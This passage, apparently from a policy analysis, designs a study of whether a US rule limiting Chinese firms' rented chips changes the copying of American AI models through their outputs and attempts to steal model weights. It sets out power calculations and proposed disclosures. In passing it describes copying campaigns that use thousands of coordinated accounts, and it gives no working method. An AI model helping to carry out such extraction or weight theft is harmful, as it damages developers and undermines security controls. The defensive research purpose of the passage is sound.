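- Companies from other countries that rent in the same data centres. They use the same chips and operators, but Anthropic and other developers treat them very differently.
- Small Chinese customers of data centres just below the threshold.

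The last group is the most promising. The threshold appears to apply to all the covered companies in a data centre together. A start-up that rents 50 H100s could therefore be exposed because another Chinese company rents 750 in the same building, while a similar start-up is not exposed in a data centre where covered companies rent fewer chips. A small customer's exposure thus has little to do with its own behaviour. But comparing these start-ups could still show little, because the operator could drop only the large customer, a start-up can easily move 50 chips' worth of work elsewhere, and few companies of that size may copy American models at all.

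Researchers should assign each company to a group by what it rented before the rule, and keep it there even if BIS later licenses the data centre it rents from. If they moved customers of licensed data centres out of the exposed group, the result would depend on which data centres BIS chose to license.

The rival theories predict different things for exposed companies, relative to the comparison group:

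| Theory | Compute | Copying through outputs | Attempts to steal weights | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity encourages theft | falls | rises | rises | grows little, because copying makes up for lost compute |
| Copied or stolen models are less useful without chips | falls | falls | falls | grows |
| Companies get round the rule | hardly changes | hardly changes | hardly changes | hardly changes |

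Anthropic's argument that limited access to chips also limits copying belongs with the second theory. Researchers would first have to measure whether companies subject to the controls lost compute. If those companies kept their compute, an unchanged number of thefts would not show how scarcity affects theft.

Researchers also need to specify when they expect theft attempts to rise or fall. By the reasoning in the section on weight theft, a company that loses compute may gain less from theft at first and more once its own models have fallen behind. Without dates, a researcher could count a fall, a rise or no change in attempts as support for the theory. One reasonable prediction would be fewer attempts by August 2027 and more by the end of 2028.

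Before 17 February, researchers could publish a plan that fixes the groups, the dates and the outcomes to record:

- each exposed company's H100-hours per month, by country
- copying campaigns and weekly exchanges attributed to each company, found with unchanged detection software
- attempted and successful weight thefts, including reports of none
- the number of months by which each company's newest model trails the best closed ones in a fixed set of tests
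- attacks that the rule should not affect, such as ordinary password theft.

If password theft appears to rise as much as copying, the likely cause is better detection or more disclosure.

The plan would also have to account for other changes around the same time. The release of a better American model can redirect copying within a day, as Anthropic saw with MiniMax. Anthropic's October safeguards sharply reduced the reasoning that copyists could extract, so copying may have been falling before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia had told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. That demand could reduce the same rentals as the rule. The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act may become law within months of the deadline.

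The starting date is also open to argument. BIS announced the rule on 15 November and it took effect on the 19th, but WilmerHale note that shipments in transit had another 30 days to arrive under the old rules. BIS also maintains that such rentals were already illegal, so a cautious data centre may have turned Chinese customers away long before November, and its "before" period would then include part of the effect. Researchers could run the analysis with several starting dates and see whether the result changes.

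### How long a study would take

Suppose developers report six campaigns per half-year before the rule, and the true effect of the rule is to raise this to nine. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The time needed is roughly:

half-years on each side = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

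The 7.85 comes from those two choices: it is (1.96 + 0.84)², slightly rounded. With rates of six and nine:

7.85 × (6 + 9) ÷ (9 − 6)² = 13.1

The study would need data for about 13 half-years before the rule and 13 after it. For a rule starting in February 2027, that means data from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, to August 2033. The "before" period would mostly cover years when few AI models were worth copying.

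| Reported campaigns per half-year after the rule | Half-years needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 7 | about 102 |
| 9 | about 13 |
| 12 | about 4 |
| 20 | about 1 |

A study with one year of data from before the rule and one year from after it could detect only a very large effect. If it found no effect, the rule might still have increased campaigns by half.

A comparison group removes some sources of error but makes this problem worse, because its numbers also vary by chance. If the comparison companies average a steady six campaigns per half-year, the calculation becomes 7.85 × (6 + 9 + 6 + 6) ÷ 9, or about 24 half-years on each side.

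With weekly data, the formula still gives about 340 weeks on each side, or six and a half years, because dividing each half-year into 26 weeks only spreads the same six campaigns more thinly.

Counting accounts or exchanges gives far larger numbers, but they add much less evidence than they would if each one were an independent event. One decision by Alibaba's managers can produce millions of exchanges, and when Anthropic closed one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. According to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns, and one reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

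A standard formula estimates how much information such linked data contain:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (number per campaign − 1) × correlation)

Suppose six campaigns use 1,000 accounts each, and the correlation between accounts in the same campaign is 0.1. The 6,000 accounts then provide as much information as 6,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 59, independent accounts. With a million accounts per campaign, that number would rise only to about 60. If all the accounts in a campaign followed the same orders exactly, the correlation would be 1, and the full set would be equivalent to six independent accounts.

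The campaigns may not be independent either, because they share resellers and respond to the same new models. If this dependence made the half-yearly counts twice as variable as the formula assumes, the study would need 26 half-years on each side.

The small number of companies also limits what a study could show. Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese developers. Suppose four were exposed to the rule and three were not. If copying grew more at every exposed company than at any unexposed one, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 35, or 2.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the lowest-ranked exposed company swapped places with the highest-ranked unexposed one, the probability of a result at least that strong would be 5.7%, which is above the threshold.

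Weekly data are still worth collecting because they can date a change precisely. If an exposed company's traffic to Claude doubled in the week its data centre cut it off, and no new model came out that week, the timing would be good evidence that the cutoff caused that company's increase. Researchers would need several such cases to draw any conclusion about the rule in general.

### The disclosures that would make a study possible

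Much of the information researchers need already exists or soon will, because the November rule's customer checks will make chip suppliers and data centres collect ownership records they previously had little reason to keep.

Almost none of this is public. BIS did not say how much computing power the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Companies may give some figures in their comments on the rule, due in mid-January, but BIS lets them keep business information out of the public version.

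The smallest useful set of disclosures would be:

- From BIS, every quarter: the number of licence applications for rented compute, the number approved and refused, and the total TPP in each group. It should also give the TPP used under the exemption for recommender systems.
- From cloud companies, every month from at least November 2025: the H100-hours rented to each covered company, the country where the chips are, and the date any service stopped because of the rule.
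- From AI developers, every month: all copying campaigns and attempted weight thefts above a fixed size, with the three dates, the number of accounts and exchanges, and the company responsible if known. They should also say when they changed their detection methods, and report months in which they found nothing.

Company names don't have to be made public, but researchers must be able to tell that the company that lost 5,000 chips in one data set is the one that increased its copying in another. An independent body could replace each company's name with a code that is the same in all three data sets, and let approved researchers study the combined data on the body's computers. BIS would probably need the commerce secretary's permission to contribute records about individual licences. Without those records, researchers could still match cloud companies' data to AI developers' data, and use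 the BIS totals to check whether the cloud companies had left out any large customers.
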